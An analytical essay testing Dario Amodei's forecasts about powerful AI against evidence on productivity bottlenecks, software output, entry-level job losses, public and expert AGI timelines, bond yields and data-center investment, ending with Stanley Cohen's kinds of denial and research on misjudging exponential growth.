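In his 2024 essay, Amodei argues that powerful AI would not transform the world within days, because someone still has to build hardware and run experiments. Intelligence, he writes, "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. He suggests asking how much a particular task would benefit from more intelligence and what else the task needs. A laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow gains little from another genius, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots.

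The other limits on progress, in his account, are the speed of the physical world, a shortage of good data, rules and institutions, the laws of physics, and the complexity of systems such as human metabolism. He expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

Biology is his most detailed case. He guesses that the field makes about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries together drive more than half of its progress. Many of them could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the immune system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He concludes from examples like this that having more researchers, and smarter ones, could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which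 would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very skeptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time and some cannot start until others have finished.

The tenfold figure is the weakest part of this argument. It comes from looking back at ideas that worked, which often seem in hindsight as though someone could have had them earlier. The many ideas that looked just as promising but failed are harder to see, and it usually took experiments to tell the two apart. If the need for experiments was the main cause of delay, more intelligence would help less than Amodei expects. But his premise does not depend on the exact number, because even a threefold increase would be an enormous change.

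### The last 5% of a job

Kamath asked what a young Indian should study to have a future. Amodei recommended work that involves people or the physical world, and argued that even a small human share of a task can be very valuable. If AI does 95% of a task and the person does 5%, he said, "you become 20 times more productive".

The figure comes from Amdahl's law, which he also applies to AI research. If AI does 95% of a one-day job k times as fast as a person, its share takes 0.95/k of a day and the person's share still takes 0.05. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/k), which reaches 20 only if the AI's share takes no time. If the AI is a hundred times as fast as the person, the speed-up is 16.8, and if it is ten times as fast, 6.9. If the person also has to spend a tenth of the original time reviewing the AI's work, the speed-up stays below 6.7 however fast the AI is.

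The law also leaves out demand, which determines whether the worker keeps the job. If every worker produces 20 times as much and customers buy five times as much, employers need only a quarter of the staff. If customers buy 30 times as much, employers need 50% more staff. In May, Amodei made the hopeful case by citing the Jevons paradox, in which something becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that total use or spending rises. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, Amodei said that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "expands to be 100% of what people do". That could happen in some occupations, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

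His real-world example was radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Amodei told Kamath that AI had overtaken radiologists at reading scans and that "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away." But he said there were no fewer radiologists, because they now walk patients through their scans.

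He is right about the numbers. In a 2025 article in *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reported that American residency programs had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that vacancies were at an all-time high. But his explanation doesn't match what radiologists do. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent much of the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching, and spoke to patients only occasionally. They still read the scans themselves. Many AI tools detect only one condition and do worse in hospitals unlike those that supplied their training data, and regulators and insurers are reluctant to let software work without a doctor.

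Radiology therefore shows that a job can survive a wrong prediction about AI, but not what happens to a job after AI has taken over its technical core, because that hasn't happened in radiology yet. It does illustrate Amdahl's law well. Even a perfect model that read every scan instantly would remove only 36% of the work, so a radiologist would get through patients about 1.6 times as fast.

### How fast AI spreads

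Amodei expects AI to spread through the economy in a way that is "fast, but not infinitely fast". He gave Patel the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A single developer can start using it at once, but in a large company the lawyers and the security team have to approve it, senior managers have to agree to spend perhaps $50 million, and someone has to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. He said large companies adopt it many months after start-ups do, though still much faster than they usually adopt anything. According to The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026), he also said at the Delhi summit that businesses were integrating AI slowly despite the advanced models available.

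Amodei has based Anthropic's compute purchases on this view. The company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate would have reached $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But a company has to order data centers a year or two ahead. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue and took in only $800 billion. He therefore bought much less compute than Anthropic would need if the economy adopted powerful AI as soon as it existed.

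Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread far more slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which greatly changed society, but over decades. Electric motors took about 40 years to pay off because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In a follow-up the same year, they stressed that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable.

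The disagreement is mainly about whether AI can do the reorganizing. Unlike an electric motor, a country of geniuses could plan the new factory, rewrite the old software and train the staff. This favors Amodei if the technology turns out as he describes. But much of the delay comes from people deciding whom to trust, who is liable for mistakes and what the law should allow, and they may decide slowly however good the advice is.

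Patel made the opposite objection. "Diffusion is cope," he told Amodei, meaning that people blame slow adoption when the models aren't good enough. He argued that if models could do the work, they should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee. Employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI could read a company's entire message history within minutes and share what it learned with every other copy, and an employer who had vetted one copy would have vetted them all. Amodei replied that delays were real and did not come only from the models' limitations.

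Surveys suggest that firms now find it easy to try AI. When France's central bank questioned some 7,000 firms early in 2026, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI, but only 31% of users had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would expect wide use with modest gains because firms still have to reorganise, and Patel would expect the same from weak models. A company that has removed most of the barriers to adoption is a better test of these two explanations.

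### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company of this kind, which sells customer-support software and gave its developers AI tools with no spending limits. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

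Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, but reached that level only in the tenth month after the announcement. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers in the same month whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate was that using AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools. Heavy users roughly tripled their output over nine months while light users gained nothing, but productive developers may have used AI more.

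This result supports both Patel and Amodei. The gain grew as developers used the tools more, so adoption took time even where managers were eager and the tools were free to staff. But after ten months, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests and output had only doubled. AI had sped up writing the code but not the rest of the job, which by Amdahl's law limited the overall gain, and each pull request still took half the time it had before.

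Some of that remaining work was review. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company responded by giving much of the checking to AI as well. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that developers later had to undo did not rise. The company thus worked around a bottleneck, as Amodei predicts, though He and colleagues caution that these measures are little help in judging how much the additional code was worth.

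### More code, but not much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happens to code after developers write it. They combined public records from GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, with Microsoft's data on which AI tools more than 100,000 developers used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many developers who seemed not to use AI were using it privately. The table shows output after a developer adopted all three kinds of tool in the study: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

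| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at every stage because people still have to review changes, decide what to build and prepare a release. Demirer and colleagues summarise this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work that AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one can replace the other, and at zero the two must come in fixed proportions.

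A simplified example shows how restrictive 0.25 is. If AI's work X and human effort H matter equally at some stage, the standard formula for that elasticity is

output = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, doubling X while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of X raises it by only 26%. A country of geniuses that only wrote code would soon approach that limit. Powerful AI as Amodei defines it would also review, test and release the code, which would raise H too. The estimate therefore describes today's tools better than the ones he predicts.

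Patel had asked Amodei in February where the "renaissance of software" was. Demirer and colleagues looked for one in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of apps in the first three months after release has not risen in any of the four, and more of the new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could provide much of the benefit, and it ends before the models of late 2026.

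### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Amodei's most specific claim about society is his forecast for jobs. In May 2025, he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. In January 2026, he repeated the prediction about half of these jobs in his essay and at Davos with the same one-to-five-year range (Fortune, 2026), which moved the latest date to January 2031.

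The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose records cover millions of American workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employers had mostly cut hiring rather than dismissed people.

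The 19% figure is a relative gap, not the share of jobs lost. Since November 2022, employment of this age group has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and risen by about 10% in the others, which leaves the first group 19% lower relative to the second (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Part of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

AI probably caused some of the decline in hiring, but the data can't show how much. When the first results came out, Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. But they also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it predates the wide use of generative AI, and that it is smaller in national surveys.

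Findings from France are similar for young people and more reassuring about everyone else. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, a shortfall of 75,000 hires a year according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But fewer permanent contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. In a survey of euro-area companies, Banque de France (2026) found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services expected faster employment growth, though this may be because thriving companies can better afford to invest in AI. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect.

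None of this comes close to half. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the American gap widened by four percentage points. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, though the gap is relative to other young workers, not a share of jobs lost. Amodei would object that an exponential technology shouldn't be extrapolated in a straight line. The payroll data also end before the strongest models of 2026 came out. The forecast can still come true, but hiring would have to fall much faster than it has so far.

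Amodei has gone back and forth on job loss. After his more hopeful argument in May about the remaining 10% of a job, he said in June that significant and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an analysis of 18 months of the company's research. Lichtenberg describes the analysis as in tension with Amodei's warnings. American unemployment was 4.2% in June, and McCrory found that it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates. He did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. If McCrory is right, unemployment would have to climb to 10% in less than three years, from mid-2027 to May 2030, to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range.

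## How many people expect human-level AI

Amodei complained to Kamath that society had not recognized what was coming, but he didn't say what would count as recognition. People may have heard of AI without worrying about it, or worry about it without expecting it to match human intelligence. They may even expect human-level AI within a few years and still make the same career and pension choices. Nearly all Americans have heard of AI, and about half are more worried than excited. There is much less evidence that they expect human-level AI soon, and even less that they have changed their plans.

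### Hearing about AI and worrying about it

The polling organization Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February, finishing the day before Kamath's video came out. It found that 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI and that 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. *Americans and AI 2026*, the report on the survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), also reports that 49% used chatbots and 24% used one every day.

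Of the same people, 2% said AI was advancing too slowly, 19% said the pace was about right, and 63% said it was too fast. In May, 71% gave a similar answer to YouGov (2026). In a further poll three weeks later, majorities of both parties and all age groups were worried about the pace. In October, AP-NORC published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

Pew Research Center also regularly asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed within two points of that since. It was 52% again in June 2026, in a survey of 3,488 adults. Models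 improved greatly in those three years but the share didn't rise, so the answers don't seem to follow what AI can do.

These figures count against part of Amodei's complaint, that the public had not become aware of the dangers. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in March, seven in ten respondents said AI would cut jobs, which is close to Amodei's own warning about employment. But people asked about "daily life" may think of fake videos and annoying customer-service bots. In the February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure. Someone can have all these worries while assuming that AI will stay roughly as capable as it is now.

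Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which brings together surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more skeptical. Like worry, though, optimism is a poor guide to whether people expect human-level AI, since they may be optimistic only about modest improvements such as better translation apps.

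### What dates the public gives

The Sentience Institute, a research group, has surveyed Americans about AI since 2021. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median forecast in the institute's 2023 survey was two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI), five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence. Taken literally, the typical American adult expected AGI by 2025 and human-level AI by 2028, about as early as Amodei does. Premise 5 would then have been false almost three years before he stated it.

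The answers are probably weak evidence of what people expect. Most people have little reason to distinguish "general" from "human-level" intelligence, and "five years" is an easy way of saying "fairly soon". Respondents also lose nothing by guessing wrong. The survey series is mainly about sentient AI and how people should treat it, so some respondents may have been thinking of a talking robot rather than a program that does accounts.

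More detailed questions get later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, reports a survey of the public from April and May 2026. It asked when a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success, and the median answer was 2037. Finishing a day's coding four times out of five falls far short of human-level AI, so anyone who expects human-level AI by 2028 should expect a model to be able to do this sooner. The two surveys questioned different people three years apart, but so large a gap suggests that the public has no settled view and that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

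Participants in another survey spent much longer on the subject, eight hours on average. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues gave economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and 401 members of the public written descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do. Members of the public gave this scenario an 18% chance on average, so they took the possibility seriously, but most did not expect it.

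### What specialists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, which its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes as an attempt to map the full range of views. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. In the spring of 2026 it asked all of them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that

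- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining these figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median year, 2047.

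Amodei's dates are much earlier than the panel's, even though his powerful AI has to meet a higher standard than the panel's AGI, which only has to outperform very good professionals at their own jobs, such as accountants at accounting. The panel's AGI does have to cover every desk job, and the experts may have allowed time for their colleagues to acknowledge that it had arrived. These differences could make the panel's dates later, but probably not by twenty years or more.

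Surveys of AI researchers give similar dates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, and the median estimate for when AI would outperform people at all tasks was 2047. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) cites two earlier surveys that put it at 2061 and 2059. The estimate moved about twelve years closer within a year or so of ChatGPT's release. The 2023 survey predates the models that reason at length and all of this year's proofs.

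Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 these forecasters gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, although their definition includes robotics, which lags behind. In 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away. People who choose to forecast AGI are probably more interested in it than most, and more inclined to believe in it.

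| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 2023 | Human-level AI | 2028 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI better than people at all tasks | 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | General AI, including robotics | 2033 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at desk jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

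The experts' long-range dates may well be too late, because their short-range forecasts were too cautious. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was nearly all of the increase expected by the end of the year. However, success at self-contained software tasks is much easier to extrapolate than success in every desk job.

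Although the experts mostly expect AGI later than Amodei does, they still expect AI to have a large effect. The institute asked them to rate its effect by 2040 on a scale from Nate Silver, an American statistician and writer, on which credit cards are a technology of the decade and electricity is a technology of the century. They gave a 70% chance to an effect at least as large as electricity's, including an 11% chance of one comparable to the rise of human beings.

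### Economists and ordinary growth

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Even in the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Economists who thought progress would stop had no scenario that matched their view, so the combined 61% chance given to moderate or rapid progress may partly reflect the choices the survey offered.

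That 61% is the average of the economists' probabilities, not a share of economists, and it makes their growth forecasts more surprising. The median economist expected the economy to grow 2.5% a year up to 2030 and in the late 2040s, compared with 2.4% in the most recent five years. When the economists were told to assume rapid progress, their median forecast for the late 2040s rose to 3.5%. At that rate the economy would double in about 20 years instead of 28. That would be a large change, but it is slower than American growth from 1951 to 1973. The AI experts expected 5.3% in the same scenario.

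The economists most often said they were cautious because technologies take time to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economy in 2050 came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. If that is right, to win over most economists Amodei would have to convince them both that his scaling curves will continue and that the country of geniuses could get around slow experiments and slow institutions.

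The sample is small. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those Karger and colleagues invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented groups. The economists were slightly more optimistic about growth than most official and private forecasters, who expected about 2%.

### Interest rates

Pollsters rarely ask people whether AI has changed their plans. They do ask about use, and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use among American adults rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November. But people can use a chatbot every day without changing their career or mortgage. Savings are better evidence of what people expect, because anyone who expects the world to change completely has a reason to save differently.

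Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, the economists who noted the earlier surveys, argue that interest rates should reveal such a belief. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way they lend less and want to borrow more, which pushes up the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The usual formula, the Ramsey rule, can include both motives:

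r = ρ + γg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption, m is the yearly risk of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, γ equal to 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30% a year, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. With growth still at 2% and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 8%.

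Nobody is certain about any of this, so the effect on an actual bond would be smaller. Take a bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years and normally yields 2% a year. If investors think there is an even chance that the payment will be worthless to them, because they will be dead or everything will be free, they will pay half as much for the bond, which raises its yield to about 4.4%. If they put the chance at 10%, the yield rises only to about 2.4%, which is too small a change to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves bond prices.

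In an earlier forum post making this argument, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The second possibility would support Amodei's claim better than any opinion poll, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Chow and colleagues also found that in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth, as the theory implies.

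Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who expect AI to make existing goods cheap have less reason to save, while those who expect it to produce a cure for aging that they would have to buy might save every dollar they can. The theory has other gaps. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) calculated that rates would rise substantially before transformative AI arrived if each household's share of AI labor depended on its wealth at the time of arrival. A later Maresca paper describes how good news about AI could instead lower bond yields by moving wealth towards people who own riskier assets.

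### What bond markets did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had seen each model as a step towards explosive growth or extinction.

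The fall was probably not a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi checked that no three releases produced the whole result and compared the release dates with Federal Reserve meetings, economic announcements and technology conferences. They also split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their predicted date for AGI earlier or later around the same time. Only releases that coincided with a move to an earlier date had a statistically significant effect.

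It is harder to say what investors were thinking. In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd reaction to a better AI model. Other economists have suggested that wealthy people save much of what they gain from AI, or that AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds another puzzle, since yields rose after the release of models that anyone can download and fell after the release of closed models.

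Bond traders were evidently not ignoring AI, although their trades don't show when they expected human-level AI. In June 2026, a commentary published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) took high long-term bond yields as a sign that the market expected AI to speed up growth. This is weak evidence, because fear of inflation and heavy government borrowing also raise yields.

### A trillion dollars of data centers

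The companies that build data centers have changed their plans more than anyone. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. By mid-2026, forecasts put that year's total at about $755 billion, or 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier.

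Not all of this spending is on AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, for example. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the figures are hard to interpret because they include other investment and because the companies increasingly lease data centers instead of building them. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment in 2026 at around $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the US, and it checked its estimate in two other ways.

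Companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI without expecting it to reach human level. Wachter and Wachter calculated that the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times more productive for the spending planned for 2027 to break even. This alone would add around five percentage points to the size of the economy by 2030, which useful office software could conceivably do. Companies may also build because they fear losing customers to a rival that builds more, whatever they believe about AGI.

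The higher growth estimates in the same paper, up to 58 extra percentage points by 2030, depend on further jumps in productivity. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a jump in each of two years, which gives a 25% chance of no jumps, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. They chose those odds to match the wide range of industry forecasts, so the spending data do not confirm them.

Their model does help explain how huge investment and calm bond markets can exist together. Faster expected growth pushes interest rates up, but uncertainty about whether the boom will happen makes people want safe assets, which pushes rates down. In their main calculation, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. Investors could therefore take a transformative boom quite seriously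 without much effect on the interest rates that Chow and colleagues proposed to watch.

### Who changed their minds in 2026

Public opinion about AI seems to have changed very little. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, which is within the margin of error. The share saying that AI is moving too fast was 63% in one poll and 71% in a later one, but different pollsters ran them, so opinion may not have changed. Still, a slight majority told Quinnipiac in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

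Professional forecasters changed their estimates more, and in both directions. During 2025, many moved their dates for AGI later, including Amodei, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Between January and April 2026, everyone on FutureSearch's list who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%, while the public's average rating of AI's importance barely changed. All of this came before the mathematical proofs of the autumn and METR's report on Anthropic, after which the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again.

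The four large technology companies that Fitzgerald follows raised their planned spending for 2026 from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion by July, and the October figure was almost the same. Microsoft made a small cut in between because its suppliers delivered late.

Amodei's claim fits some of these groups much better than others. It is hard to apply to companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, or to a public that has worried about AI since 2023. It fits the economists best, since they think substantial progress is likely but still forecast an economy that grows much as it does now. The experts who put AGI at around 2050 follow the field closely and were answering a precise question about it, so they are better described as disagreeing with Amodei about the date, by more than 20 years, than as being in denial.

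## Denial, ignorance and reasoned doubt

Polls can show that most people don't expect human-level AI soon, but not that they are explaining away the evidence, as the people on Amodei's beach do. Respondents may never have looked at the evidence, or may have looked carefully and reached a different conclusion.

### Three kinds of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen grew up in South Africa under apartheid and wondered why people who read the same newspapers as he did seemed not to see what was around them. His book *States of Denial* (2001) usefully sorts denials by what people refuse to accept.

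1. Literal denial: they reject the fact. A government insists that there was no massacre.

2. Interpretive denial: they accept that something happened but give it a different meaning. The army moved the villagers, but this was a "transfer of population" and not a forced expulsion.

3. Implicatory denial: they accept the fact and its meaning but avoid what follows from it. Children are starving, but what can an ordinary person do?

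The trick-of-the-light remark describes interpretive denial, though it sounds like literal denial because the people on the beach say there is no tsunami. They see a shape on the horizon but explain it as something harmless. The equivalent for AI would be to watch a model prove a theorem and dismiss the proof as autocomplete. Someone who said the company had faked the proof would be in literal denial.

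Cohen adds that calling "I didn't know" a denial assumes the speaker did know. He also points out that some denials are true, as when a government denies a massacre it did not commit. His cases were mostly past atrocities that witnesses had documented. Human-level AI is a forecast, so nobody can yet know whether it will arrive on Amodei's dates. People can be in denial about what models do now or how fast they have improved, but it is much harder to be in denial about what will happen in 2028.

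### How to tell denial from doubt

Someone who isn't preparing for human-level AI may be in denial, but she may also never have heard that anyone expects it. She may have heard but not thought about it, because she has a sick parent and rent to pay. She may have studied the evidence and found it weak, or she may be waiting for stronger evidence, such as a model that does an office job for a year. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside because she makes the same career and pension choices in each.

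Denial is the best explanation for someone's doubts about human-level AI when they have the evidence, would accept the same kind of evidence on another subject, and have a motive to reject it here. For example, an investor might forecast sales for a living by extending past trends, yet dismiss every chart of AI progress because "trends don't last", while owning a firm that would be worthless if the charts were right. His double standard would show that he is in denial. The motive alone would prove little, because almost everyone would like their own skills to stay valuable, and people who have staked their careers on AI have a motive to believe in it.

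These conditions give different results for four people who might all seem to be ignoring the wave.

The first is a voter who has never used a current model. The political scientist Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, criticizes a *New Yorker* essayist who called AI "frankly gross" and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. The Dutch historian Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, suspects that many skeptics tried ChatGPT once in 2023, saw it write a bad limerick and never went back. Such people lack the evidence, so they are ignorant or out of date rather than in denial. The exception is someone who avoids the models so as not to find out what they can do. Cohen counts such avoidance as a conscious form of denial, and compares it to taking a different route so as not to see homeless people.

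A researcher who thinks today's methods lack something essential has plenty of evidence and has given reasons for reading it differently. Sutskever, who believes models generalize far worse than people, is an example. Whether such a researcher is in denial depends on how she treats new results. If she said in 2024 that no language model would ever do a certain task, and one did it in 2026, she should have changed her view at least a little. If she accepts benchmark gains as proof of progress from her preferred method but not from language models, her doubt starts to look like the investor's.

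An executive who pays for AI but plans no change in staffing is a harder case, and probably a common one. VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* cites a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organizations had increased their AI investment in 2025 and 91% planned to do so again in 2026. The executive may expect the tools to help her staff rather than replace them, or expect adoption to take a decade. But if the investment plan she showed the board assumes that AI will do a third of the work, while her staffing plan assumes that it will do none, she has accepted the forecast and avoided its consequences. The exception is if she knows what is coming and is hiding it from the staff, which Cohen would call lying.

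The last is a minister who accepts the forecast and does nothing. He doesn't dispute the evidence or what it means, so the trick-of-the-light charge doesn't apply to him. He may be in implicatory denial, but only if there is something useful he could do. Mounk, who thinks AI is "if anything, underhyped", admits to a version of this. He finds it hard to act on what he believes, and most articles in the magazine he publishes have nothing to do with AI.

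### Underestimating exponential growth

People can also misjudge AI without any wish to avoid the truth. In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people the start of a fast-growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the result with a formula. Where the true series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

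α × e^(βb)

β is the share of the true exponent that a person takes into account. α reflects how willing they are in general to name large numbers, and is usually 1 or slightly more. For most people, β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs.

Suppose an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach 22,026 in 1980. With an α of 1, someone with a β of 0.20 would predict about 400, and someone with a β of 0.04 would predict about 180.

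More data made people's predictions of exponential growth worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same rise as three, five or seven numbers. Predictions from three numbers were about three times as high as predictions from seven, probably because the steps between seven numbers look smaller. If the same holds for products, overall growth is harder to notice when a company releases a slightly better model every few weeks than when it makes one large jump.

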